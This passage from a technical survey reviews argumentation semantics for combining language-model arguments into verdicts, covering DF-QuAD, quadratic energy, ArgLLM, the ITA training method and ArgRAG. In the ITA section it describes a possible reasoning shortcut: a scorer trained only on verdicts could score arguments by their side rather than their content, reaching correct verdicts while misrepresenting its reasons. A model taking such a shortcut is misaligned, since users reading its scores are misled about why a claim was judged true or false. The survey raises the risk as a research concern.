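- Strict monotonicity: such a change always makes some difference.
- Duality: attacks and supports have mirror-image effects.
- Open-mindedness: enough evidence can bring any argument as close to 0 or 1 as one likes.

*Argumentation for Common Ground* (2026) uses argument graphs to look for agreement between people in conflict. It reports that DF-QuAD and quadratic energy both satisfy balance, monotonicity and duality, but only quadratic energy satisfies strict monotonicity. DF-QuAD fails strict monotonicity because it saturates, so once an attacker has a strength of 1, adding another has no effect. A user's correction under DF-QuAD therefore can't backfire, but it may do nothing.

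Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026), in *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework*, argue that the existing rules give conflicting and sometimes unintuitive results even on tiny graphs. In one of their examples, a claim about AI and employment starts at 0.5 and has an attacker at 0.9 and supporters at 0.1 and 0.2. It ends at 0.19 under DF-QuAD, 0.37 under quadratic energy and 0.41 under the Euler-based semantics. They also report 0.62 for a fourth rule, modelled on neural networks, and conclude that semantics can give opposite results. But their formula for that rule gives 0.35, so all four rules lower the claim's strength in this example.

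Their other counterexamples are more convincing. Under the Euler-based and neural-network rules, an argument with a base score of 1 stays at 1 whatever attacks it. They also object that DF-QuAD reduces an argument from 1 to 0 when it has a single attacker at full strength, and think 0.5 would be more sensible. That preference is a matter of taste, since Dung's grounded semantics would also reject the argument.

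Alfano and colleagues propose two new rules based on the difference between the sides relative to their total. Both rules square the energy, keep its sign, and divide by the sum of all the attackers' and supporters' strengths (or, in a variant, by the larger of the two sides' totals). Modified quadratic energy puts the result into the old formula in place of E. In their example, an argument starts at 1 and has two more attackers than supporters, all at full strength. Quadratic energy gives it 0.2 however many there are of each, while the modified rule gives 0.2 for two attackers against none but 0.9 for seven against five. The other rule, DReLU, rescales the base score to a range from −1 to 1, adds the same quantity, limits the result to that range, and converts it back to the original scale.

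The table shows the four rules applied to the cases above, each with a neutral root. The two new rules use the sum of both sides, and DReLU gives the base score and the other arguments equal weight.

| Case | DF-QuAD | Quadratic energy | Modified quadratic energy | DReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporter at 0.85, attacker at 0.70 | 0.575 | 0.511 | 0.500 | 0.507 |
| The same, with a 0.9 reply to the attacker | 0.890 | 0.588 | 0.515 | 0.664 |
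| Supporter at 0.85, attacker at 0.70 written twice | 0.470 | 0.384 | 0.491 | 0.433 |
| Six supporters at 0.8, six attackers at 0.5 | 0.508 | 0.882 | 0.574 | 0.708 |
| Two supporters at 0.4, one attacker at 0.7 | 0.470 | 0.505 | 0.500 | 0.503 |

The new rules avoid the extremes in the six-against-six case. But modified quadratic energy leaves the Kepler claim only about 0.0001 above 0.5, so it is hardly an improvement for trees with one argument on each side. Duplicating the attacker affects the result under every rule in the table.

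The new rules don't always converge on graphs with cycles either. Alfano and colleagues prove that a smoothed version of DReLU converges whenever each argument belongs to at most one cycle. It also converges if the designer scales down the influence of attackers and supporters far enough, but then they can't change a base score as much. On 3,000 random test graphs, the new rules converged at least 95% of the time without scaling.

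### Leaving the calculation to a language model

A designer could skip the formulas, give a language model the whole debate and ask which arguments come out strongest. In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025) tested how close language models' answers come to those of a formal semantics. They used 19 short debates from the website DebatePedia and the three acts of the jury play *Twelve Angry Men*, with 325 arguments in total and 303 links that people had already marked as attacks or supports. The researchers removed the links, listed the arguments in their original order and asked four models from 2024 to rank them from strongest to weakest.

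They compared the models' rankings with those of QuAD, the predecessor of DF-QuAD, with every base score set to 0.5. QuAD calculates one value from the attackers alone and one from the supporters alone, and averages them if an argument has both. This averaging causes the jumps that DF-QuAD was designed to remove. For example, an argument with a base score of 0.5 and one supporter at 0.8 has a final strength of 0.9. Adding an attacker with a strength of zero lowers the argument's strength to 0.7 under QuAD but leaves it at 0.9 under DF-QuAD.

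The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. With a plain instruction, the models averaged 0.09 on DebatePedia and 0.08 on the play, so their rankings were almost unrelated to QuAD's. The best method, which showed them three worked examples with step-by-step reasoning and an explicit list of links, raised the averages to 0.42 and 0.26. The models did worse on longer debates. With the same method, they scored 0.35 on the play's last act, which has 11 arguments, but only 0.25 and 0.19 on the first two, which have 39 and 33.

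The order and length of the arguments should not matter, but both affected the rankings. When the researchers shuffled the arguments without changing the graph, Llama 3 70B's agreement fell from 0.40 to 0.30 on DebatePedia and from 0.25 to 0.14 on the play, even with the best method. Under the plain instruction, average agreement was 0.38 for the shortest quarter of the arguments but 0.08 for the second-longest quarter. Worked examples with reasoning largely removed the effect of length. Sanayei and colleagues think the examples also reduced the effect of position, but agreement still ranged from 0.29 for the earliest quarter of the arguments to 0.71 for the second.

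These numbers probably understate what the models could do. Because all base scores are equal, QuAD's ranking depends only on the links, but the models were also instructed to consider each argument's logical strength. A model that ranked a well-reasoned argument above a poor one would be marked down if QuAD ranked the poor one higher because of its links. QuAD also gives 0.5 to every argument with no attackers or supporters, so the order of those arguments relative to each other is arbitrary.

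Newer models still have this problem. Misra, Orvieto and colleagues (2026), in *GRASP*, had six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, rank the arguments in 300 machine-written debates. The models agreed only weakly, with an average tau of 0.34 in one kind of debate and 0.31 in the other. When each model instead rated only how strongly each argument attacks each of the others, and a fixed formula turned the ratings into a ranking, agreement rose to 0.62 and 0.63. Explaining the criterion to the models without using the formula raised agreement only to 0.39 in the first kind of debate and lowered it to 0.06 in the second. Higher agreement doesn't show that the rankings are right, and a formula that combines hundreds of ratings will smooth out some of the differences between models in any case. The formula's scores also didn't correlate with people's ratings of how convincing the arguments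 were.

Han and colleagues made the most direct comparison, because their debates have known outcomes. They gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash the complete graph, including the links, their weights and all the scores, and asked it for the verdict. It was right 75.1% of the time, compared with 78.4% for an edge-weighted version of DF-QuAD on the same graph.

Models can learn to follow such procedures more closely. *Enhancing Conflict Resolution in Language Models via Abstract Argumentation* (2024) trains them to compute the grounded extension step by step, starting with the arguments that nothing attacks. But a few lines of code can do this calculation, so there is little reason to leave it to a model that may get it wrong.

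Finding the links is harder. Sanayei and colleagues also asked the models to reconstruct the graphs, and scored them from 0 to 1, with penalties for both invented and missing links. The best averages were 0.71 on DebatePedia and 0.59 on the play. ArgLLM avoids this problem because it requests each argument as an attack or a support, so the links are known from the start. A system that extracts its graph from an existing debate has to find the links in the text, and even an exact calculation can't correct a link that the model got wrong.

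## Where the argument scores come from

A semantics computes final strengths exactly, but the base scores it starts from are usually a language model's estimates. In the Kepler example with a neutral root, lowering the supporting argument's score from 0.85 to 0.65 would change the verdict from "true" to "false".

Before language models, people usually supplied the base scores. *From User Preferences to Base Score Extraction Functions in Gradual Argumentation* (2026) describes systems that took them from experts, users' votes for and against each argument, film critics' verdicts or one user's preferences. These scores could be subjective, but it was clear where they came from. When a model rates an argument at 85%, it is much less clear what the percentage refers to.

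### What a base score measures

Researchers who study argument quality distinguish several properties that a single score combines. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) collects the standard definitions. A premise is acceptable if it is rational to believe, and relevant if it helps establish or undermine the conclusion. Premises are sufficient if together they make it rational to draw the conclusion. An argument is effective if it persuades its audience.

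The supporting argument about Kepler is that his works were once controversial. This is probably true and somewhat relevant, but it falls far short of establishing a ban. A model that scored only the argument's truth might give it 0.95, which would put a neutral root at 0.625. If the model scored only sufficiency, it might give the argument 0.2, and the root would be 0.25.

Scores can also measure persuasiveness. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (2024) counts as dimensions of quality whether the reasons make the author seem trustworthy and whether they stir emotions that make people willing to agree, but neither makes a claim more likely to be true.

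ArgLLM's scoring prompt combines relevance and truth in one number, the likelihood that the argument is "valid". In their pilot, Freedman and colleagues also tried two other prompts, one for a quality score based on factuality, relevance and effectiveness, and one for a certainty score based on clarity, coherence and evidence. The certainty prompt did not include the parent statement, so the model could not judge relevance.

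With a neutral root, the quality prompt had the highest accuracy, at 0.624 averaged across the three prompts for writing arguments. The prompt that ArgLLM eventually used averaged 0.609. The certainty prompt, which left out the parent, did worst at 0.584, but the prompts differ in too many ways to isolate the cause. ArgLLM's final prompt did best only with a scored root, where the same family of prompts also set the claim's own score.

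One remedy is to score the dimensions separately, as Han and colleagues do for arguments and links. *ARGORA* (2026) rates each argument on relevance to the task, supporting evidence and logical soundness, and averages the ratings. A drawback of averaging is that an argument with 0.1 for relevance and 0.9 for the other two still gets 0.63. Multiplying the three would give 0.08. ARGORA also excludes scores of exactly 0 and 1 to keep extreme scores from dominating the graph.

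### Whether models judge arguments as people do

Base scores can be checked against people's judgements. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026) had 12 open-weight models compare pairs of arguments from a collection of 1,271 on 20 topics. For each pair, the model chose the argument that had better logic, had better rhetoric or did more to resolve the disagreement. A statistical model then turned these choices into strength scores.

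The best model, Llama-70B, reached a kappa of 0.493 with human choices, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Its strength scores had correlations of 0.33 to 0.48 with those derived from people's choices. The models changed at most 7.75% of their choices across three runs, so random noise in their answers does not explain most of their disagreement with people.

Some of it probably came from the human judgments, since only one crowd worker judged each pair. Experts disagree too. In *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments* (2020), three experts scored arguments on 15 dimensions, and their agreement ranged from 0.26 for emotional appeal to 0.51 for overall quality, where 1 would again be perfect. Freedman and colleagues expected such variation, so they judged ArgLLM's scores by the accuracy of the resulting verdicts.

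A model may also judge an argument by whether it agrees with the conclusion. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) studies how easily arguments sway models that act as judges in legal cases. When the larger models resisted persuasion, the best explanation seemed to be that they had formed their own view of the question. A model that scores arguments this way would give low scores to every argument for a claim it already considers false. The tree's result would then be the model's direct answer, presented as a balance of reasons.

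### How well models state their confidence

There is much more research on a related ability, stating how likely an answer is to be correct. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 80% of the time when it states 80% confidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions. Average confidence was 88%, but only 79% of the answers were correct. The models were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones.

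The task in one of the six sets is close to scoring an argument, because the model stated its confidence in an answer it was shown instead of answering a question itself. About half of those answers contained invented facts. Models tended to be overconfident here too, which suggests that a plausible but invented argument may get a high base score.

Stronger models can do much better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower is better, and guessing among four options with a stated confidence of 25% gives 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, about the same as a person with internet access, at 0.105. But five models did worse than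 guessing, including the fairly new Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367.

The score a model writes may also not match its internal signal of whether it is correct. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this internal signal is well calibrated but almost unrelated to the signal behind the model's stated confidence. Adjusting the stated number to match the internal signal greatly improved calibration. This adjustment requires access to the model's internals, which most commercial models don't provide.

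Calibration is harder to define for arguments than for answers, because one can count how often a model's answers are right but not how often its arguments are compelling. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026), which presents a system for reviewing machine-written descriptions of data, therefore calls its argument strengths "comparison scores, not calibrated probabilities". In that system, as in ArgLLM, the agent that writes an argument also sets its base score.

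### Asking for a score or measuring agreement

A system can also estimate a model's confidence without asking for a number, by having it answer several times and measuring how much the answers agree. Zhou and colleagues compared three such methods with ArgLLM's direct request for a score. Each method draws ten samples from the model and uses a smaller language model to judge which samples imply or contradict each other:

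- Semantic entropy groups samples that imply each other and measures how widely the model's probability is spread over the groups. If all ten samples make the same point, the entropy is zero.
- Eccentricity places the samples in a mathematical space according to how strongly they imply one another, and measures their average distance from the centre.
- LUQ, short for "long-text uncertainty quantification", compares the samples in pairs and averages how far each pair leans towards implication over contradiction.

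The raw results do not lie neatly between 0 and 1, so Zhou and colleagues sorted them into 20 equal-sized groups and spread the groups evenly over that range. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o mini on the three sets of claims from the original ArgLLM study, with both depths and both kinds of root, for a total of 36 settings with 500 claims each. Semantic entropy needs the model's internal word probabilities, so they could not use it with GPT-4o mini.

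The table gives each method's accuracy averaged over its settings.

| Scoring method | Neutral root | Scored root | Settings in which it was best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 0.644 | 0.683 | 25 of 36 |
| LUQ | 0.574 | 0.672 | 10 of 36 |
| Eccentricity | 0.508 | 0.644 | 1 of 36 |
| Semantic entropy (two models only) | 0.543 | 0.637 | 1 of 24 |

The direct request was the best method in 25 settings, including one tie, and was never significantly worse than the best. It led the next best method by at most 14.6 percentage points and trailed the best by at most 2.8. On the two models that could run semantic entropy, it averaged 0.622 with a neutral root and 0.646 with a scored one.

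The methods are easier to compare with a neutral root. With a scored root, every method used the same directly requested score for the claim, because the sampling methods can only assess text that the model itself generates. That shared score hides most of the differences between the methods. With a neutral root, the verdict depended on the arguments alone, and eccentricity was barely better than guessing.

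Zhou and colleagues suggest that arguments are too long and contentious for the sampling methods, and that the conversion to a scale from 0 to 1 adds noise. A more basic problem is that agreement between samples measures how predictable an argument is, which has little to do with its quality. A model may produce ten different arguments for a claim because the claim has many good arguments in its favour, or produce the same argument ten times because it is repeating a popular misconception. The conversion also forces the scores to spread evenly, so about half the arguments score below 0.5 however good they are.

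The result supports asking the model directly, which also takes far less computation. It gives weaker support to Zhou and colleagues' further conclusion that such scores can be well calibrated. They calculated Brier scores for the final strengths of the claims, and a system that always answered 0.5 would get 0.25. With directly requested scores, ArgLLM did worse than that in 11 of the 36 settings, all with the two smaller models. With GPT-4o mini it always did better, with Brier scores between 0.135 and 0.225. Zhou and colleagues ran each setting only once, and all three models are now old.

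### Training the scores on verdicts

The accuracy of verdicts can be used to train the scores as well as to compare them. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) proposes inference-time argumentation (ITA), which uses the semantics both to help train the model and to compute the verdict. ITA uses trees of depth 1 with a neutral root. A language model determines how many supporting and attacking arguments to write and generates them all in one reply. A separate scoring model gives each argument a base score, and DF-QuAD then computes the claim's final strength.

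ITA labels a claim "false" if its strength is at most 1/3, "true" if it is at least 2/3, and "uncertain" in between. If the root is neutral, a "true" verdict therefore requires the combined support S to exceed the combined attack A by at least 1/3. The Kepler claim, at 0.575, would be "uncertain".

The scoring model takes a prompt with the claim, the argument and the relation between them. A small added network converts the model's internal representation of that text into a score between 0 and 1, so the model doesn't generate the score as text. The model is trained in two phases.

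The first stage trains only the small network. It fits the network to the scores the language model gives when prompted directly, so the scoring model starts out close to an ordinary prompted scorer.

The second phase trains on the correct verdicts for the claims, so no one has to label any argument. "True" counts as 1, "uncertain" as 0.5 and "false" as 0, and the error is the squared difference between this target and the claim's final strength. If the correct verdict on the Kepler claim is "false", the error is 0.575² = 0.33. Back-propagation, the standard method for training neural networks, calculates how a small change in each part of the model would affect the error. It works through DF-QuAD because the rule's output changes smoothly with its inputs. Lowering the supporter's score by 0.1 would reduce the claim's strength by 0.05, and so would raising the attacker's score by 0.1. Training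 therefore pushes the scorer equally hard to lower the supporter's score and to raise the attacker's, whichever argument it misjudged.

Saturation weakens this signal. If the claim had a second supporter at 0.9, lowering the first one's score by 0.1 would reduce the claim's strength by only 0.005. An argument therefore has little influence on training when there is a strong one on the same side.

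Freedman and colleagues also test two additional training goals that concern the arguments themselves:

- The consistency loss penalises differences between the scores of three paraphrases of the same argument. GPT-5 wrote the paraphrases.
- The ranking loss uses sets of four arguments on the same side of a claim, which GPT-5 wrote in descending order of quality. It applies a penalty whenever a better argument does not score at least 0.1 higher than a worse one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to reproduce GPT-5's order for an argument to stay in the set.

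The last part of ITA uses reinforcement learning to train the model that writes the arguments. The model writes two sets of arguments for each claim, the fixed scorer and DF-QuAD compute a strength from each set, and training makes the set with the higher reward more likely. The reward is 100 if the verdict is correct and falls steadily as the strength moves away from the correct range. For example, a strength of 0.575 gets a reward of 100 if the claim is uncertain, 72.5 if it is true and 27.5 if it is false. Output that the system can't parse into arguments gets −1,000. The reward includes no check on whether the arguments are true.

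### What the training achieved

The main experiments use Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. The training set has 1,000 claims, about a third for each verdict. One test set, TFU, has 750 claims in similar proportions. The other has 1,746 real-world claims from AVeriTeC, a fact-checking dataset. Most of these are false, so Freedman and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for the three verdicts. Guessing would give about 0.33 on either set.

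The table's ranking column shows how closely the scores match GPT-5's quality ranking of new arguments, where 1 is a perfect match. The trained scorers differ in whose arguments they learned from and in whether training included the ranking and consistency losses. All were tested on arguments written by Qwen3-8B.

| System | TFU | AVeriTeC | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no training | 0.635 | 0.454 | – |
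| Direct answer, fine-tuned on verdicts | 0.659 | 0.446 | – |
| Direct answer, reinforcement learning | 0.592 | 0.485 | – |
| Arguments, every base score 0.5 | 0.555 | 0.405 | – |
| Arguments, prompted scores | 0.585 | 0.406 | 0.878 |
| Scorer trained on Qwen's arguments, verdicts only | 0.588 | 0.415 | 0.525 |
| Scorer trained on Qwen's arguments, all losses | 0.590 | 0.471 | 0.944 |
| Scorer trained on GPT-5's arguments, verdicts only | 0.677 | 0.460 | 0.709 |
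| Scorer trained on GPT-5's arguments, all losses | 0.584 | 0.466 | 0.921 |
| Trained argument writer, prompted scores | 0.591 | 0.426 | – |

Prompting the model to score the arguments adds little accuracy. When every argument has a base score of 0.5, the verdict depends only on the number of arguments on each side. Three supporters and one attacker give 0.69, or "true", while three supporters and two attackers give 0.56, or "uncertain". Replacing the constant 0.5 scores with the model's own ratings raised accuracy by three points on TFU and by a tenth of a point on AVeriTeC.

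Training the scorer helped more. The best trained scorer reached 0.677 on TFU, nine points above prompted scores. The best direct answer scored lower, at 0.659, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap widely (0.643 to 0.712 and 0.624 to 0.692). On AVeriTeC, the best argumentative system reached 0.471 and the best direct one 0.485, again with overlapping intervals. So training the scorer can raise argumentative systems to roughly the level of direct answers, at least for this model.

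The improvement on TFU is fragile. Only one of the four trained scorers achieved it, and the other three were within half a point of prompted scores. Adding the ranking and consistency losses to the best scorer reduced its accuracy by nine points. When Freedman and colleagues retrained the scorers with quadratic energy instead of DF-QuAD, that drop disappeared, and both scorers trained on GPT-5's arguments reached about 0.68. With another model, Gemma-4-E4B, the best trained scorers beat prompted scores by 2.5 points on TFU and four on AVeriTeC, but at 0.517 and 0.404 they were still below the direct answers, which reached 0.524 and 0.444.

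The TFU test may also overstate how good the trained systems are. Its true and false claims come from a set of trivia questions and its uncertain ones from a set of debate topics, and the training claims are split between sources in a similar way. A scorer could learn to recognise a debatable topic and give it balanced scores without weighing the arguments. AVeriTeC has no such clue, and the scorer that does best on TFU leads the untrained direct answer by only 0.6 points there, compared with 4.2 on TFU. Similarly, fine-tuning the direct answer improves its results on TFU but makes them slightly worse on AVeriTeC.

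Training the argument writer had little effect on accuracy. With prompted scores, it raised accuracy by 0.6 points on TFU and two points on AVeriTeC, but with either of two trained scorers, it lowered accuracy slightly on both datasets. Freedman and colleagues suggest that the new arguments may have differed too much from those the scorer had learned from. Training the writer took 11 to 19 hours on three high-end processors, while the second phase of training the scorer took 10 to 20 minutes.

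### Whether a trained score still measures quality

Training on verdicts did make the scores more consistent. The average variance between paraphrases of the same argument fell from 0.013 with prompted scores to between 0.005 and 0.008 with trained ones. A variance of 0.013 means rewording an argument typically shifts its score by about 11 percentage points. In the Kepler example, where only 15 points separate the two arguments, rewording both could change the verdict.

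But training on verdicts alone made the scores worse at ranking arguments by quality. Agreement with GPT-5's ranking fell from 0.878 to 0.525 for the scorer trained on Qwen's arguments and to 0.709 for the one trained on GPT-5's arguments. The latter had the best accuracy on TFU. Freedman and colleagues suggest that noise in the machine-written data may be part of the reason.

Another possible reason is a reasoning shortcut. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, illustrate it with a self-driving car that must stop if it detects a pedestrian or a red light. If training only checks whether the car stops correctly, the car may learn to report a red light whenever it sees a pedestrian. It would then make the right decision but give the wrong reason for it. The mistake becomes dangerous under a new rule that lets the car pass a red light in an emergency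 if no pedestrians are on the road.

ITA's scorer could take a similar shortcut, because its prompt includes the claim and shows which side the argument is on. If it can detect that a claim is false, it can give every attacker 1 and every supporter 0, regardless of their content. As long as there is at least one attacker, the claim's strength is then 0 and the training error is zero. The verdict would still follow exactly from the scores, but the scores would no longer describe the arguments. A user who read the tree would see good arguments with low scores and have no way to tell why.

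The ranking test compares arguments on the same side of the same claim, so a scorer that relied entirely on the shortcut could not rank them at all. Agreement of 0.525 and 0.709 shows that the trained scores still track quality to some extent, though less well than the prompted ones. GPT-5 produced the reference order, which includes only arguments on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed, so the test covers fairly clear cases and gives little evidence about people's judgements. Freedman and colleagues leave a comparison with human ratings to future work.

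Marconato and colleagues note that accuracy alone can't reveal such shortcuts, and that one remedy is to supervise the intermediate concepts directly. The ranking loss does this in a limited way and raised agreement with GPT-5's order above 0.92 for both scorers. Training with this loss doesn't always reduce accuracy, since the scorer that ranked arguments best was also the most accurate argumentative system on AVeriTeC.

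## Graphs built from retrieved evidence and extracted rules

Training can improve how a model scores arguments, but it can't supply facts the model never learned. In ArgLLM, the arguments, their base scores and any score for the claim itself all come from one model, so a misconception in its training text can affect all three. The tree then seems to contain several signs that the claim is true, when they all come from one error. For the claim that Spain once banned Kepler's works, a list of the books Spain banned would be better evidence than both of the model's arguments.

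Some systems take their arguments from text outside the model, either passages from documents or written rules such as a company policy. A person can then compare an argument with the text it came from.

Models are usually given documents through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program called a retriever picks the passages most similar to the question and the model reads them before it answers. But a similar passage can still be irrelevant or false, and two passages can contradict each other. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) reports that models become less reliable when the conflicting passages come from sources of differing credibility. Argument graphs are meant to handle such conflicts.

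### ArgRAG

Zhu, Potyka and colleagues (2025), in *ArgRAG*, replace the model's reading of the passages with a graph. Their system works in four steps:

1. A retriever finds the 5 or 10 passages most similar to the claim. Each passage becomes an argument and the claim becomes the root, all with a base score of 0.5.
2. A language model labels each passage as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. The system drops the irrelevant passages and links the others to the claim.
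3. In one further call, the model lists the pairs of remaining passages that support or contradict each other. The system links each pair in both directions.
4. Quadratic energy computes the final strengths. The verdict is "true" if the claim ends at 0.5 or above.

If the model labels every passage irrelevant, the system asks it for a verdict without any passages.

Here the model supplies only labels, not arguments or scores. The two-way links create cycles, so the system changes the strengths continuously until they settle.

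Without the links between passages, ArgRAG would be a majority vote. Every passage would keep its strength of 0.5, and the side with more passages would decide the claim, with ties counting as "true". The third step adjusts these strengths, so a passage counts for more when others support it and for less when others contradict it.

In Zhu and colleagues' main example, passages 1 and 2 support the claim and passage 3 contradicts it. The strengths they publish fit only one set of links between the passages, in which 1 and 2 support each other and 1 and 3 attack each other. Passage 2 has only a supporter, so it rises from 0.5 to 0.61. Passage 3 has only an attacker and falls to 0.39. Passage 1 has one of each and ends at 0.52. The claim's energy is 0.52 + 0.61 − 0.39 = 0.74, which gives the claim a strength of about 0.68, and the verdict is "true".

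Now suppose a user looks up the studies behind the passages and judges the one behind passage 1 poor and the one behind passage 3 good. The user changes the base scores of passages 1 and 3 to 0.1 and 0.9. The final scores of the three passages are then 0.09, 0.50 and 0.89, the claim's score drops to 0.46, and the verdict becomes "false".

ArgRAG can also turn the graph into a sentence that names the strongest argument on each side. For this graph, Zhu and colleagues give passage 2 as the reason for rejecting passage 3. But in the only graph that fits their numbers, passage 3's sole attacker is passage 1. The written summary can therefore be wrong even when the calculation is right, so a user who wants to dispute the verdict would do better to check the graph.

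### Results on health and political claims

Zhu and colleagues tested ArgRAG on two sets of claims. PubHealth contains claims about public health, and the passages for them came from a December 2018 copy of the English Wikipedia. RAGuard contains claims by US presidential candidates from 2000 to 2024. Its passages come from Reddit discussions and include a good deal of misinformation.

The experiments compared ArgRAG with a model answering directly without documents and with four methods in which the model reads retrieved passages. In plain retrieval, the model answers in one word. Filtered retrieval adds an instruction to consider only directly relevant evidence. In the third retrieval method, the model writes an explanation and a score from 0 to 100, and in the fourth, it also reasons step by step. The table gives the accuracies with ten passages.

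| Method | PubHealth, GPT-3.5 | PubHealth, GPT-4o mini | PubHealth, GPT-4.1 mini | RAGuard, GPT-3.5 | RAGuard, GPT-4o mini | RAGuard, GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 0.826 | 0.840 | 0.838 | 0.768 | 0.771 | 0.725 |
| Plain retrieval | 0.735 | 0.722 | 0.670 | 0.697 | 0.713 | 0.716 |
| Filtered retrieval | 0.756 | 0.711 | 0.654 | 0.691 | 0.713 | 0.703 |
| Explanation and score | 0.617 | 0.754 | 0.648 | 0.627 | 0.752 | 0.737 |
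| Chain of thought | 0.618 | 0.749 | 0.647 | 0.618 | 0.755 | 0.719 |
| ArgRAG | 0.838 | 0.855 | 0.898 | 0.804 | 0.813 | 0.804 |

ArgRAG was the most accurate method in every column. It also ranked first in every column with five passages, though its accuracy was up to about one percentage point lower.

ArgRAG beat the best of the other retrieval methods by 6 to 23 points, but those methods are a weak baseline. With one exception, they did worse than the same model with no documents, so the retrieved passages mostly lowered their accuracy. Compared with the model answering without documents, which is a better baseline, ArgRAG gained 1 to 6 points on PubHealth and 4 to 8 on RAGuard. The larger gains on RAGuard make sense because its passages conflict most. The advantage may not carry over to other data. When Han and colleagues re-tested ArgRAG on three other datasets in 2026, it was less accurate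 than a newer model that simply read the passages.

Part of the gain probably comes from dropping irrelevant passages. The baselines are prompted to judge whether the evidence supports the claim, and a model may answer "false" just because the passages don't mention the claim. ArgRAG removes such passages if the model labels them correctly, and uses the model's direct answer if none are left, so some of its correct verdicts may be direct answers. Telling the model to ignore irrelevant evidence did not have the same effect. With ten passages, this instruction helped only GPT-3.5 on PubHealth.

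Zhu and colleagues also ran ArgRAG without the links between passages, which amounts to a majority vote. This version was still more accurate than the direct answer, so labelling and counting account for some of the improvement. The rest comes from the full argument graph, which was even more accurate, particularly on RAGuard, although its accuracy varied more when the researchers reworded the prompts.

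Accuracy fell when the retriever's similarity scores replaced the uniform base scores. A passage can closely resemble a claim without being reliable. Using DF-QuAD or the Euler-based semantics instead of quadratic energy made little difference, as in ArgLLM.

### Wrong labels

ArgLLM limits the effect of a bad argument mainly by giving it a low score. ArgRAG can't do this unless a user steps in, because every passage starts at 0.5 and the labels determine the rest. If the model had labelled passage 2 in the example as contradicting the claim, with the other links unchanged, the claim would have ended at 0.41 instead of 0.68. A mistake about the link between two passages can matter much less. If the model had missed the contradiction between passages 1 and 3, the claim would have moved only from 0.68 to 0.69.

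A common mistake is to treat evidence that doesn't mention a claim as evidence against it. *LLMpedia* (2026), which checks encyclopedia articles that language models write from memory, warns that a naive judge makes this mistake and so rates the articles as less accurate than they are. Its checking prompt therefore allows the verdict "refuted" only if the evidence explicitly states something incompatible with the claim. If the claim is that a company was founded in 1850, a passage that gives 1920 as the founding year refutes it, but a company history that gives no founding year doesn't.

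ArgRAG's labels make this mistake easy. The prompt defines irrelevant evidence as "unrelated to the claim", so a passage that is on topic but gives no evidence for or against the claim fits none of the three labels. The prompt also defines contradiction broadly, to include evidence that "counters or limits" the claim. A passage reporting that a drug works only in adults therefore attacks the claim "the drug works" as strongly as one reporting that it doesn't work at all.

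A single label may not suit a whole passage, either. Zhu and colleagues note that a long passage can contain several arguments, some of which may contradict each other, and they plan to extract smaller arguments. Claims about what someone said cause a further problem, because whether a candidate said that unemployment fell is a separate question from whether it did, and a passage may provide evidence for only one of them.

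Simple checks can catch some of these errors. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) describes a system in which a language model labels the passages and proposes a verdict, and a program then tests the verdict against the labels. A verdict of "supported" or "refuted" requires at least one passage with the matching label and a confidence of 0.6 or higher. If the model has labelled some passages as supporting the claim and others as refuting it, the program accepts only "conflicting evidence". For claims with words such as "said" or "announced", a second model call checks whether the passages establish the speaker, the statement and its time. A verdict that fails any test becomes "not enough information".

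That system gives no verdict where ArgRAG would weigh the two sides, so it avoids some wrong verdicts but gives fewer overall. Its tests also can't detect a label that is wrong but consistent with the rest of the reply. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) uses a prompt that requires an exact quotation from the source for each label. A program or a person can then at least confirm that the quotation appears in the source and see what the label is based on.

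### Passages that copy one source

News sites reprint agency reports, and people on Reddit repeat one another's posts, so a retriever that looks for similar text is likely to return several copies. In the example above, if passage 2 were only a reprint of passage 1, each side would have one independent passage. Without passage 2, the claim would end at exactly 0.5.

Links between passages can make copied articles distort the verdict more than they would in a plain vote. Suppose that four independent, unlinked passages support a claim and three copies of one article contradict it. A vote would go four to three in favour. But the model will probably label the copies as supporting one another, since they agree in every detail. The strength of each copy then rises from 0.5 to about 0.88, for a total of 2.63 against 2.00 for the four independent passages. The claim's strength falls to 0.36 and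 the verdict is "false".

ArgRAG's prompt asks whether two passages reinforce each other but doesn't account for their sources. The prompt in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* tells the model not to infer truth from "source counts", but such an instruction has no effect on a gradual semantics that adds up strengths. Copies must therefore be removed before the calculation, as with repeated arguments in ArgLLM. Exact reprints are easy to find by comparing the text. Differently worded articles that rely on the same press release are harder to find, because their texts may not reveal the connection.

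### ArgCheck and the ranking of sources

ArgRAG gives an anonymous post the same starting score as a medical journal. *Advancing fact-checking for large language models via argumentative reasoning* (Chen, Lv and colleagues, 2026) presents ArgCheck, which gives some sources priority over others. According to Han and colleagues, ArgCheck collects evidence about a claim, applies these priorities, and then uses grounded semantics to determine which evidence to accept. The accepted evidence guides a language model that gives the verdict.

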